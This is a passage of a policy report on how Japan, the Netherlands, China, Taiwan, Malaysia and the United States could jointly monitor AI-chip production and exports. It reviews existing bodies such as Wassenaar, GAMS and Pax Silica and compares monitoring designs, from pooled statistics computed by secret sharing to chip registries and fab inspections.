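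BIS will find it much harder to check what happens afterwards. Its officers can visit a buyer in China only with the Chinese trade ministry's cooperation, so the list of remote users depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

The policy is controversial. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the H200s will help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without making them any less determined to switch to Chinese chips. Beijing's behaviour supports the second point. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Together, they have about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI.

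American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a location check on chips in Hong Kong would correctly place them in China but would not show whether anyone had broken the law. To find out, investigators would need to use a registry to match each chip to a licence.

### Licences for five more destinations, and limits on remote use

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. It exempts American-owned buyers only if the exporter files reports. BIS should therefore learn about almost every legal shipment to Malaysia from either a licence application or one of these reports, but Malaysia receives neither.

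The same rule limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere in the world can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Until then BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position it stated in 2009 and again in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Chinese companies made use of this. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune, summarising the Wall Street Journal).

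The new limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre needs a licence above roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, and that the limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

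An investigator checking the limit would need the data centre's usage logs and would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. A cluster of 760 H100s is too small for satellites to pick out reliably, so BIS will depend on what operators report and on tips from competitors or employees.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Companies that relied on BIS's published opinions have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treats those rentals as suspect. Such disputes may be harder to resolve because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to interpret it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

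Malaysia's objections are partly commercial. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor now needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor next door can import without one. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also refused to exclude Chinese investors, who may be among the customers the rule is meant to find.

The Malaysian government could also be punished for failures it cannot detect. The penalties BIS lists for countries that "tolerate evasion" include a lower status under American export rules. Malaysian customs can show that it seizes undeclared servers, but without import records it has little way of showing how many it missed.

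## The bodies that already bring these governments together

The United States and Malaysia already have a memorandum on chip supply chains, and both signed a regional agreement on supply chains in 2023. Neither document gave Malaysia's trade minister the list of chip importers he wanted.

*Chip Diplomacy* (Hess and Kleinhans, 2023) lists 15 government partnerships on chips that began between June 2021 and September 2023, none of which includes China. The only regular government meeting on chips that includes both China and Taiwan is older and much less well known.

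### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries had kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members include Japan, the Netherlands, the United States, South Korea, Germany and Russia, but not China, Taiwan or Malaysia.

Members agree on common lists of goods to control, which include some chips and lithography machines. Each government then decides on its own licences, and no member can stop another from approving a sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out what members should tell each other about dual-use goods:

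- For most listed items, they report the licences they refused, as totals, twice a year.
- For items on a shorter "sensitive" list, they report each refusal within 60 days, including the names of the buyer and any middlemen. They also report approved sales twice a year, as totals for each destination.
- A member that approves a sale of a sensitive item must tell the others if one of them refused essentially the same sale in the previous three years.

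These reports cover only sales to countries outside the arrangement. If ASML sells a listed machine to Samsung in South Korea, the Netherlands has nothing to report, because both countries are members. Taiwan is not a member, so a sale to TSMC could be covered, but for most listed items the Netherlands would report only a refusal to license the sale. Even if every member followed the rules, the reports would leave out most of the world's legal trade in chipmaking machines.

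The notices of individual refusals are more useful for detecting diversion, since a buyer refused in one country may try another. But members must keep the notices confidential, so Malaysia and Taiwan have no right to see them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide everything by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia blocked several additions to the control lists, and that a growing number of governments and the EU adopted the blocked controls themselves. Other updates have passed. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, but mentions none for chips. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* is therefore too sweeping when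 it claims that Russia has vetoed updates to the lists since 2022.

China has never applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a diplomat in Vienna quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), republished from the South China Morning Post. Chinese officials held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008. Beijing complains that such export control groups are not inclusive or transparent enough. It also has some reason to expect a refusal, because any of Wassenaar's 42 members could keep it out and it was not admitted to a similar group for missile technology after applying in 2004. China has nevertheless borrowed from the Wassenaar lists for its own controls, including those on drones.

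### Arrangements for early warning

The EU and the United States launched their Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, during the chip shortage. Its officials set up a joint early-warning mechanism for disruptions to chip supplies and another for sharing information about subsidies. In April 2024 the two sides extended both for three years and said the early-warning mechanism had proved useful for following the gallium and germanium markets. The Netherlands takes part through the EU.

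The mechanism is an administrative arrangement between officials and does not require companies to supply data. This is a serious weakness because each side can pass on only what it already knows, and in the Nexperia shortage companies held the important facts. The council has done little since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it is unclear how much officials still use the mechanism.

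The EU has made similar promises to other partners. In June 2023 the European Commission and South Korea's trade ministry agreed to exchange information on the chip supply chain. This exchange could eventually fill part of the largest gap in a six-country system. The EU and Singapore have also promised a "seamless exchange of relevant information" under their partnership. Hess and Kleinhans warn against reading too much into such documents, which often commit governments only to steps such as "exploring the creation of" a task force.

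The supply chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework contains firmer obligations. Fourteen countries signed it in November 2023, including the United States, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea and Singapore, and it took effect in February 2024. China and Taiwan did not sign. Each member must tell the others which sectors and goods it considers critical. A member facing a disruption can ask for an emergency meeting, which should take place within 15 days. The members have also set up a team to work on semiconductors.

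Fifteen days would be quick enough for a shortage that builds up over months, like the 2026 memory shortage, but too slow for a car factory with five days' stock. The agreement also doesn't require members to hand over companies' confidential information, so governments could begin an emergency meeting with the same gaps in knowledge they had in 2021. Trump promised in 2023 to end the wider framework if he returned to office, so building anything permanent on it would be risky.

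The OECD has done more than either of these bodies to make countries' figures comparable, through its chip definitions and its database of fab capacity. It has 38 members, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and normally decides by consensus. China, Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, but the OECD can work with outsiders on particular subjects. Taiwan takes part in its steel committee, for example, under the name "Chinese Taipei".

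From 2016 China exchanged figures on steelmaking capacity with other governments in a forum supported by the OECD. It left at the end of 2019, although most other members wanted the work to continue. The forum aimed to reduce excess capacity, much of it Chinese, so other governments could use China's data to argue that it should close steelworks. A chip forum could lose China in the same way if members suspected it of serving export controls.

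### The semiconductor authorities' meeting

The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) includes all six governments except Malaysia, counting the Netherlands as part of the EU. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission founded it, and Taiwan joined later, followed by China, according to *Semiconductors*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

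China and Taiwan have both attended GAMS meetings. GAMS's *Chairman's Summary* (2014) records delegations from China and "Chinese Taipei" at a meeting in Fukuoka, Japan. *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022) is the text of a talk that Alan Wolff, a former deputy director-general of the WTO, gave to officials from all six parties, including China and Taiwan, at that year's meeting in Nagano.

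The officials meet once a year to consider recommendations from the World Semiconductor Council, which brings together the chip industry associations of the same six members. The companies have maintained relations despite considerable political tension. An executive of the memory maker YMTC chaired the council's meeting in Qingdao, China (World Semiconductor Council, 2025), even though YMTC is on the American Entity List. In June 2026, executives from TSMC, Samsung and AMD led their delegations at the meeting in Geneva, which a Chinese delegation also attended. The next meeting is due in Shanghai in May 2027.

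GAMS helped to abolish tariffs on packages that contain several chips, and its members have shared information about counterfeit chips and encryption rules. Its most relevant work for monitoring is an exchange of information on subsidies. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) counts 42 government support programmes that the members have reviewed, and says the exchange filled gaps left by the WTO's reporting system. The exchange is unusual because China and the United States rarely explain their chip subsidies to each other face to face.

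That exchange is now in doubt. The members began reviewing another 12 programmes in 2023 and discussed them in Berlin in 2024 and in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. But they disagree about what counts as a support programme, and by June 2026 they had given no sign of planning a subsidies workshop for their October meeting in Sapporo, Japan. The industry council asked them to decide whether to finish reviewing the 12, start on others or make the exchange informal.

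The industry associations also collect data from fabs themselves. All six pool figures on emissions of perfluorinated compounds, powerful greenhouse gases that fabs use for etching and cleaning, and they publish only the totals. Five of the six have begun to collect figures on water, including the amount used for each unit of wafer area produced. Calculating that ratio requires each fab to know how much wafer area it made:

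wafer area produced = water used ÷ water used per unit of area

An association with both figures on the right-hand side of the equation could therefore calculate its region's wafer output, even though nobody designed the survey to measure production. The results would be too coarse for finding diverted accelerators, because they would not separate advanced wafers from ordinary ones. But the survey does show that chip companies in rival countries will fill in the same form when it keeps individual companies anonymous and cannot be used to restrict their sales.

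A larger role for GAMS would change its character, because its purpose is to promote trade and companies take part because it helps to open markets. If American officials used its figures to tighten export controls, the Chinese association would have strong reason to stop supplying them. GAMS's work on trade is also under strain. An industry association can join the council only if its government has abolished chip tariffs or promised to do so soon, yet the United States now has a tariff on some advanced chips.

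### Memoranda between two governments

The United States and Malaysia signed their memorandum on chip supply chains in May 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands signed one on semiconductors in June 2023. Such memoranda are usually statements of intent. They can give officials a reason to meet and a contact to call, but either side can ignore them without breaking the law.

The American-Malaysian memorandum probably did not lead to a working exchange of chip data, since after four years Malaysia still lacked even the importers' names. The Japanese-Dutch memorandum came just as both countries were introducing controls on chipmaking machines. It could help them compare licence decisions, but they have published nothing to suggest that they regularly exchange licence records.

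Taiwan has separate arrangements with Washington. It also joined the United States, Japan and South Korea in a group that newspapers called "Chip 4", whose officials met in February 2023 to discuss supply chain resilience. The four governments had not released a founding document by October 2023, and Hess and Kleinhans thought they probably never would, partly because Beijing regarded the group as American coercion.

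A trade deal can impose stronger duties than a memorandum. According to Just Security, the US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade requires Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations in exchange for better access to the American market. This suggests that governments would also want something in return for promising to share production data.

China has its own channels for talking to European chip companies without the United States. In May 2025 its commerce ministry brought together more than 40 Chinese and European chip firms to discuss closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, European enterprises vow to deepen semiconductor ties* (2025). Exchanging production records would require much more cooperation than a meeting about business ties.

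### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to build supply chains for AI among friendly countries, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it, and the State Department launched it at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

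Published lists of the members differ because several countries took part before they signed. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that announced the declaration in December. Counts of the parties added in June 2026 also differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, but the State Department's list had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

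The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June 2026. The announcement by the Government of the Netherlands (2026) gives a July date, but it also describes the EU's June signature as still to come. The Dutch government hoped for investment in AI, more high-tech jobs and greater resilience across the whole supply chain. The European Commission signed for the EU two days later and linked the decision to its plans for a new chip law, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

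Signing on to Pax Silica has not protected the Netherlands from American pressure. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister who signed, spent the following autumn fighting the MATCH Act. Members can evidently agree that secure supply chains are important and still disagree about who may decide what ASML sells.

#### Taiwan, Malaysia and China

Despite its importance in chipmaking, Taiwan was not a founding signatory. The initiative's website listed Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as making "guest contributions" to the first summit. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Helberg said that Taiwan had attended and "contributed a great deal", but that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei.

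In January 2026, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to Focus Taiwan. Helberg called this a "major milestone" but gave no date for full entry (Taipei Times, 2026). The statement brought Taiwan close to the group but did not make it a signatory of the declaration. That may be enough for cooperation on investment, but a monitoring system would need Taiwan's status to be clearer, since somebody has to be responsible for TSMC's records.

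Malaysia had no role at the launch. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, says Malaysia, India and several other countries were absent because they lacked cutting-edge abilities in any critical stage of the chain. That explanation now looks weaker, because India had joined by June 2026, as Herald Business reported from the second summit. Political alignment probably matters at least as much as technical ability. Malaysia's ties to Chinese investors and Washington's worries about smuggling give both governments reasons to hesitate over Malaysia's entry.

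The partnership excludes China by design. Its aims include reducing dependence on China, so Beijing could hardly join without endorsing a policy directed against its own exports. The State Department, however, says the partnership is "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted by The Tribune.

#### No duty to share data

The declaration is not legally binding, so it cannot oblige anyone to share data such as production figures. The Elcano Royal Institute describes it as a statement of intent that creates no new instruments between governments or with companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in March that the declaration did not yet have any licensing requirements attached.

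The June summit also suggests that monitoring is not a priority, since government officials talked about fair competition and policies favourable to innovation. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on AI that favours growth over strict regulation. Pax Silica could still become a forum for negotiating data exchange, since Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States have all signed its declaration. Its members would first have to write the obligations that the declaration lacks.

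### The case for a group of supplier states

Some American experts want a smaller body with stronger powers. An article in Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would coordinate controls, first on chipmaking machines and then on the rest of the supply chain. Russia could not veto its decisions because it would not be a member.

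One argument for a standing group is that Chinese firms stockpiled older immersion machines after the 2023 agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, while the Dutch controls did not yet cover them. A standing group could agree on a list of controlled machines and a common start date, which would leave buyers less time to stockpile. Common rules would also address American toolmakers' complaint that they lose orders to competitors in allied countries.

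Just Security adds that companies would face fewer conflicting orders. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. If the Netherlands restricted a machine under Dutch law, ASML would not need to cite an American rule. This would ease the legal conflict but probably not the political one, because China could still restrict minerals in response to a coordinated ban, whichever country's law it used.

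The proposed STRIDE Act (Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act) would direct the US secretary of state to work out shared objectives with allies and align export controls on machines, materials, design software and skilled people. It also covers chemicals such as photoresist, which would make Japan especially important.

The Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act of 2025 was introduced in the House in November 2025 and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. It was not among the three chip export measures that news reports found in the December 2025 defence bill. If it became law, American diplomats would have to seek an agreement, but the Dutch and Japanese governments could still refuse.

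The original CoCom had advantages that a new one would lack. Its members largely agreed that the Soviet Union was a threat, and under a 1951 law the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold the Soviets controlled goods. Today the allies disagree about China. CSIS calls the idea that Washington can align allied export controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". Supporters of the new group see the MATCH Act as a modern equivalent of the 1951 law, but an ally that joins under threat may share as little as it can.

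A supplier group could still help with monitoring. In CoCom, a member that wanted to sell a restricted item to the Soviet bloc generally had to ask the others for an exception, so they all learned about the sale before it happened. If the new group adopted that rule, its members would have a shared record of almost every controlled machine that their companies legally sold to China. They could use it to estimate the capacity of Chinese fabs much better than they can from customs codes. The record would leave out Chinese-made machines, and China would have no reason to correct errors in it.

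The *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, begins by accusing the Chinese Communist Party of trying to dominate the chip industry through espionage and evasion of export controls. This language rules out any Chinese role. A group founded on that basis could help its members find diverted goods, but it could not verify an agreement that included China.

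### Where each government has a seat

| Body | Japan | Netherlands | China | Taiwan | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member | Member | No | No | No | Member |
| EU-US early-warning mechanism | No | Through the EU | No | No | No | Party |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement | Signed | No | No | No | Signed | Signed |
| OECD | Member | Member | No | On some committees | No | Member |
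| Semiconductor authorities' meeting (GAMS) | Party | Through the EU | Party | Party, as "Chinese Taipei" | No | Party |
| US-Malaysia memorandum | No | No | No | No | Signed | Signed |
| Japan-Netherlands memorandum | Signed | Signed | No | No | No | No |
| Pax Silica declaration | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, June 2026 | No | Endorsed its principles, January 2026 | Not at the launch | Signed, December 2025 |

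Taiwan is missing from some of these bodies mainly because its legal status is disputed. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China objects when international bodies treat it as one. Wassenaar admits only states, and its criteria for new members include joining treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, that are closed to Taiwan in practice. Taiwan can more easily join bodies that admit economies or customs territories. It belongs to the WTO as a customs territory, and the words "Government/Authorities" in the name of GAMS allow its officials to attend while leaving open whether Taiwan is a country.

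China's absence from some of these bodies has more to do with the purpose of each one. The United States and its partners created several of them to reduce their dependence on China, and Beijing has chosen not to apply to Wassenaar. China does take part in GAMS, where it has commercial interests to defend and Taiwan participates under a name Beijing accepts. Its absence elsewhere therefore does not prove that it would refuse all joint work on chips.

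Malaysia's absence from GAMS is probably the easiest gap to close. The meeting grew out of cooperation between the main chipmaking economies, and Malaysia mostly packages chips. But it has belonged since the 1990s to the WTO's Information Technology Agreement, which abolishes tariffs on chips, so the industry council's tariff condition should not keep Malaysian companies out.

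## How a six-party monitoring system could be built

Six governments that wanted to monitor the chip supply chain together could do as little as compile quarterly figures on fab capacity, or as much as let foreign inspectors into their fabs. The table sets out four designs, from least to most intrusive. A government could accept one without committing to the next.

| Design | What each government gives | Who holds the data | Main cost |
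|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics | Quarterly totals for capacity, output and stocks of each type of chip | National statistical offices, with a small secretariat for the totals | Companies' time |
| Shipment notices | Seller, buyer, product, quantity and address for each planned export of AI accelerators | The exporting and importing governments | Officials to read and check the notices |
| Chip registry with audits | Identity, owner and address of every accelerator, and each transfer | A shared body, or each government for its own territory | Auditors and secure software |
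| Declared fabs with inspections | Production records and access to the buildings | An international inspectorate | Permanent staff, and some risk to trade secrets |

### Pooled statistics

Each government would survey its own companies every quarter, using the OECD's definitions of chips and fabs, and share only the national totals. If 500 companies each spent 20 hours on each survey at $100 an hour, the surveys would cost them $4 million a year. Governments could use the totals to spot a developing shortage, but not to trace individual chips.

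An article in The Diplomat proposed something similar in 2023 for a "Semi7" of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The group would start by mapping the supply chain together to find the stages that a crisis over Taiwan would interrupt. It would have the advantage of including South Korea and Germany, but would leave out China and Malaysia, which matter most for cheap chips.

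A shared map could also show a rival where to apply pressure, but the main chokepoints are already public. China targeted Nexperia's plant in Dongguan without such a map, and the United States did the same with ASML. Data on stocks is more sensitive. If Beijing knew that American companies held 40 days' supply of gallium, it would know how long a ban had to last before factories stopped. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing stocks only as a combined total for all members.

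Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about sharing data, because detailed figures on rivals' stocks and output would make it easier for them to raise prices together. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices, with fines of $300 million and $185 million. American antitrust agencies used to consider an exchange of data generally safe if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, and each figure covered five or more companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. The agencies wrote that guidance for health care, but other industries relied on it too. They withdrew it in 2023.

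The chip industry could hardly have met those conditions anyway, because too few companies make high-bandwidth memory and TSMC earns far more than a quarter of foundry revenue. Companies would be safer reporting to their own governments under a legal duty than exchanging figures with one another. The governments could then share more detail among themselves than they published.

### Adding up figures that nobody will reveal

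Even a national total can reveal a company's secrets. Nearly all of Taiwan's advanced chips come from TSMC, so a figure for Taiwan is practically a figure for TSMC. The governments could send their numbers to a trusted outsider to add up, but the law bars most national statistical offices from sharing sensitive data this way, according to *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023).

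Additive secret sharing avoids the need for an outsider. Each government splits its figure into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each participant. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) sets out the version for three parties. A party with a secret number x picks two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and calculates a third share:

r₃ = x − r₁ − r₂ (mod p)

"Mod p" means the count starts again at zero when it reaches p, as a clock does at twelve. Cryptographers usually choose a large prime number for p, but 10,000 is easier to follow and works just as well for addition.

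Suppose Taiwan made 800,000 accelerators in a year, China 150,000 and the United States 50,000 (invented figures). In thousands, their secrets are 800, 150 and 50. Taiwan splits its secret into three shares. It picks the first two at random, 3,417 and 8,260, and then chooses 9,123 as the third so that the shares add up to 20,800. That total is equivalent to 800 because the count restarts at zero each time it reaches 10,000. China and the United States split their own figures in the same way.

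| Whose secret | Share Taiwan holds | Share China holds | Share the US holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (800) | 3,417 | 8,260 | 9,123 |
| China (150) | 5,908 | 2,731 | 1,511 |
| United States (50) | 7,046 | 664 | 2,340 |
| **Column total, which the holder announces** | **6,371** | **1,655** | **2,974** |

Each government adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 11,000, which is 1,000 after the count restarts, so all three governments now know that they made a million accelerators between them. Taiwan has seen only one of China's shares, 5,908, which would look just as random if China had made none or 5 million.

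*Private Location Sharing for Decentralized Routing services* (2022) notes that a secret can be rebuilt from its shares only if all the shareholders take part. But the total itself reveals some information. If Taiwan and the United States compared their own figures, they could subtract their combined output of 850 from the total of 1,000 and learn China's output. With six parties, five would have to work together to do this, so China might still worry if it expected the other five to cooperate against it.

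Some calculations of this kind can run up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones, according to the United Nations guide. Sums are among the fastest, and a quarterly total for six countries would be easy to compute. The first large practical use was an auction in Denmark in January 2008. More recently, the statistical offices of the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy took part in a trial that totalled the value of goods traded without any office disclosing its own figures. The trial showed that the software worked, but it used data that were already public, so it did not test whether governments would trust the software with secrets.

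Secret sharing can't prove that the inputs are true. If China entered 100 instead of 150, the total would be 950 and the calculation would look normal. The governments could make later checks easier by exchanging a cryptographic fingerprint of each figure beforehand. The fingerprint hides the figure but stops a government from changing it afterwards. An inspector could then compare the original figure with the factory's records, though those records might contain the same false figure.

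The method could also check one country's records against another's. Memory makers would enter the number of stacks they had sold as a positive number, and accelerator makers would enter the number they had used, wasted or kept as a negative one. If the total was far from zero, somebody's records would be wrong or incomplete, though nobody would know whose. South Korea would have to take part for this to be worthwhile.

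### Notice before shipment

Under a notice system, the exporting government would tell the importing government about a shipment of accelerators before it left. The importing government could then check the buyer and object if something looked wrong. Customs services would keep their own records, and third governments would receive no information.

Governments already notify each other of planned shipments of chemicals used to make illegal drugs. A 1988 United Nations convention, which 191 states and the EU have joined, lets an importing country ask for advance notice of such shipments. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, has run an online system for the notices since 2006. By July 2025, governments had sent about 500,000 notices, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). More than 190 countries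 and territories used the system in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments (UN News, 2026).

In March 2025 the system helped stop three tons of a chemical, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. According to the United Nations, governments had put the chemical under international control only three months earlier. A quick warning can therefore work even for a newly listed product.

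The record also shows two ways such a system can fail. Importing governments had viewed only 85 per cent of the notices, leaving about 75,000 unopened, and viewing a notice is much less work than checking the buyer. Traffickers have also switched to unlisted chemicals, including "designer" ones made to get around the lists. INCB has responded with a voluntary system for unlisted chemicals, but governments had sent only 2,400 notices through it by July 2025. Chip designers can also legally design around controls, as Nvidia did when it built the H20 to stay within American limits.

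INCB considers free trade zones another weak point for chemicals, and they are probably one for chips too. Malaysian customs seized AI servers in such a zone in October 2026.

The drug system's import estimates would be an especially useful model for Malaysia. Importing countries publish estimates of how much of certain chemicals they legitimately need each year, and exporters can compare these with the orders they receive. Malaysia could base a similar estimate for accelerators on electricity. If an accelerator and its cooling need 2 kilowatts, a data centre with a 50-megawatt connection can power about 25,000 of them, so an order for 60,000 would need an explanation.

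Shipment notices would also give Malaysia the importers' names it lacks, and checking them would take few staff. If Malaysia received 2,000 notices a year and each took half a day to check, the work would occupy about five officials.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for China. Almost every government wants to keep fentanyl ingredients away from traffickers, so an importing government has good reason to act on a warning. China has no such reason to stop accelerators that Washington doesn't want it to have, so notices would work better between Taiwan and Malaysia than between either of them and China.

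### Who would run a chip registry

Scher and Thiergart argue that registering chips is more reliable than searching for data centres, partly because many small data centres can train a model together. Deciding who would keep the records is harder.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It would develop in four phases:

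1. The United States and its allies give advanced AI chips unique identities and record transfers in a registry.
2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors check some of the chips at random.
3. Chipmakers build in security features, which could include location checks.
4. Members stop selling large numbers of these chips to countries that don't meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

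Belfield estimates that the registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Starting this way would cost little, since only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. But the list includes no server builders or resellers, so the registry would miss many of the sales through which smugglers obtain chips. It would also miss most of China's own production, because the list leaves out Huawei and SMIC.

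Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two sets of records. Factories would report how many advanced chips they made, the chips' specifications and who bought them, while a separate database would track each chip's owners. Inspectors would make surprise visits and compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and data centres' purchases. They suggest several possible models for the body in charge, including the IAEA, which can inspect nuclear sites, and Intelsat, which was set up to run satellites. Because these models differ so much, the body's powers remain unclear.

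The same proposal would let American and EU officials and the "Chip 4" governments decide which chips to register. China and Malaysia would have no say in that decision, which would make it harder to persuade them to join.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives China a much larger role. A technical body overseen by an executive council would maintain the rules, and any council member could veto changes. The United States and China would also run their own checks. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any, even within a country. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that owners could not explain missing chips as scrap.

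This would probably suit Beijing better than a database at BIS, but it would be much more demanding for everyone. The technical body would have to approve every transfer, so a cloud company couldn't move a rack to another building without its permission.

An exact list of where a country keeps its accelerators would also be valuable to hackers and military planners. According to the draft agreement, one advantage of concentrating chips is that they are easier to disable if a country breaks the rules. A government could reasonably refuse to hand over such a list. As a compromise, each government could keep the full records at home and give the shared body only a fingerprint of each entry. Auditors would choose fingerprints at random, and the government would then have to reveal those entries and show the auditors the chips.

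Export agencies lack the staff to carry out the audits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close its resource gap. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send particular chips back for inspection. Auditors would not have to travel, but this would annoy honest owners, who would have to take working machines apart.

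At an assumed $2,000 each, 6,000 random checks a year would cost $12 million. Six governments could afford this, and they would probably find it harder to agree on access than on the budget.

### Declared fabs with inspections

In the most intrusive design, each government would declare its advanced fabs, their machines and their planned output, and foreign inspectors would check the declarations inside the factories. The draft superintelligence agreement would extend monitoring to memory, packaging, testing and server assembly, and would halt production of AI chips wherever monitoring was impossible.

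Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at one fab takes about ten people, so twenty fabs would need about 200. At an assumed $250,000 per inspector, that would cost about $50 million a year. The companies would worry far more about what the inspectors might learn than about the cost.

The chemical industry has faced a similar problem since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Each year, governments declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These declarations cover past activity and plans for the coming year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Inspectors then visit some of the plants. They carried out 241 of these inspections in 2019.

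Under the convention's confidentiality annex, governments can mark the information they supply as confidential, and inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. A government can reject individual inspectors in advance. When one member demands a "challenge" inspection of another, the host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. The US Senate went further and barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis.

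Fabs could adopt most of these rules. Inspectors could count wafers at the gates without seeing the process settings, and Taiwan could reject inspectors from China. Yield would be harder to protect, because anyone who counts both the dies and the rejects can calculate it. The inspectors could do that calculation on a computer that stays in the fab and report only whether the records balance.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, checks on declared sites have worked much better than the search for undeclared ones. Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 with an incomplete declaration, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the procedure exists to investigate suspected violations of this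 kind.

Industry support also helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies helped negotiate its rules, whereas the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets (Belfield). That treaty still has no inspectors. Governments that want to inspect fabs would be wise to let TSMC, Samsung and SMIC help write the confidentiality rules.

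### Which governments would join

None of the six has announced a position on these designs, so the table is an informed guess based on their interests and their behaviour in earlier disputes.

| Government | Pooled statistics | Shipment notices | Chip registry with audits | Declared fabs with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Join, to warn its carmakers of shortages | Join, since it already licenses sensitive exports | Join, if its allies do | Hesitate, to protect its suppliers' materials and methods |
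| Netherlands | Join through the EU | Join, especially if this eased American pressure | Join, if European companies' data stayed in Europe | Accept, though inspectors would want ASML's service records |
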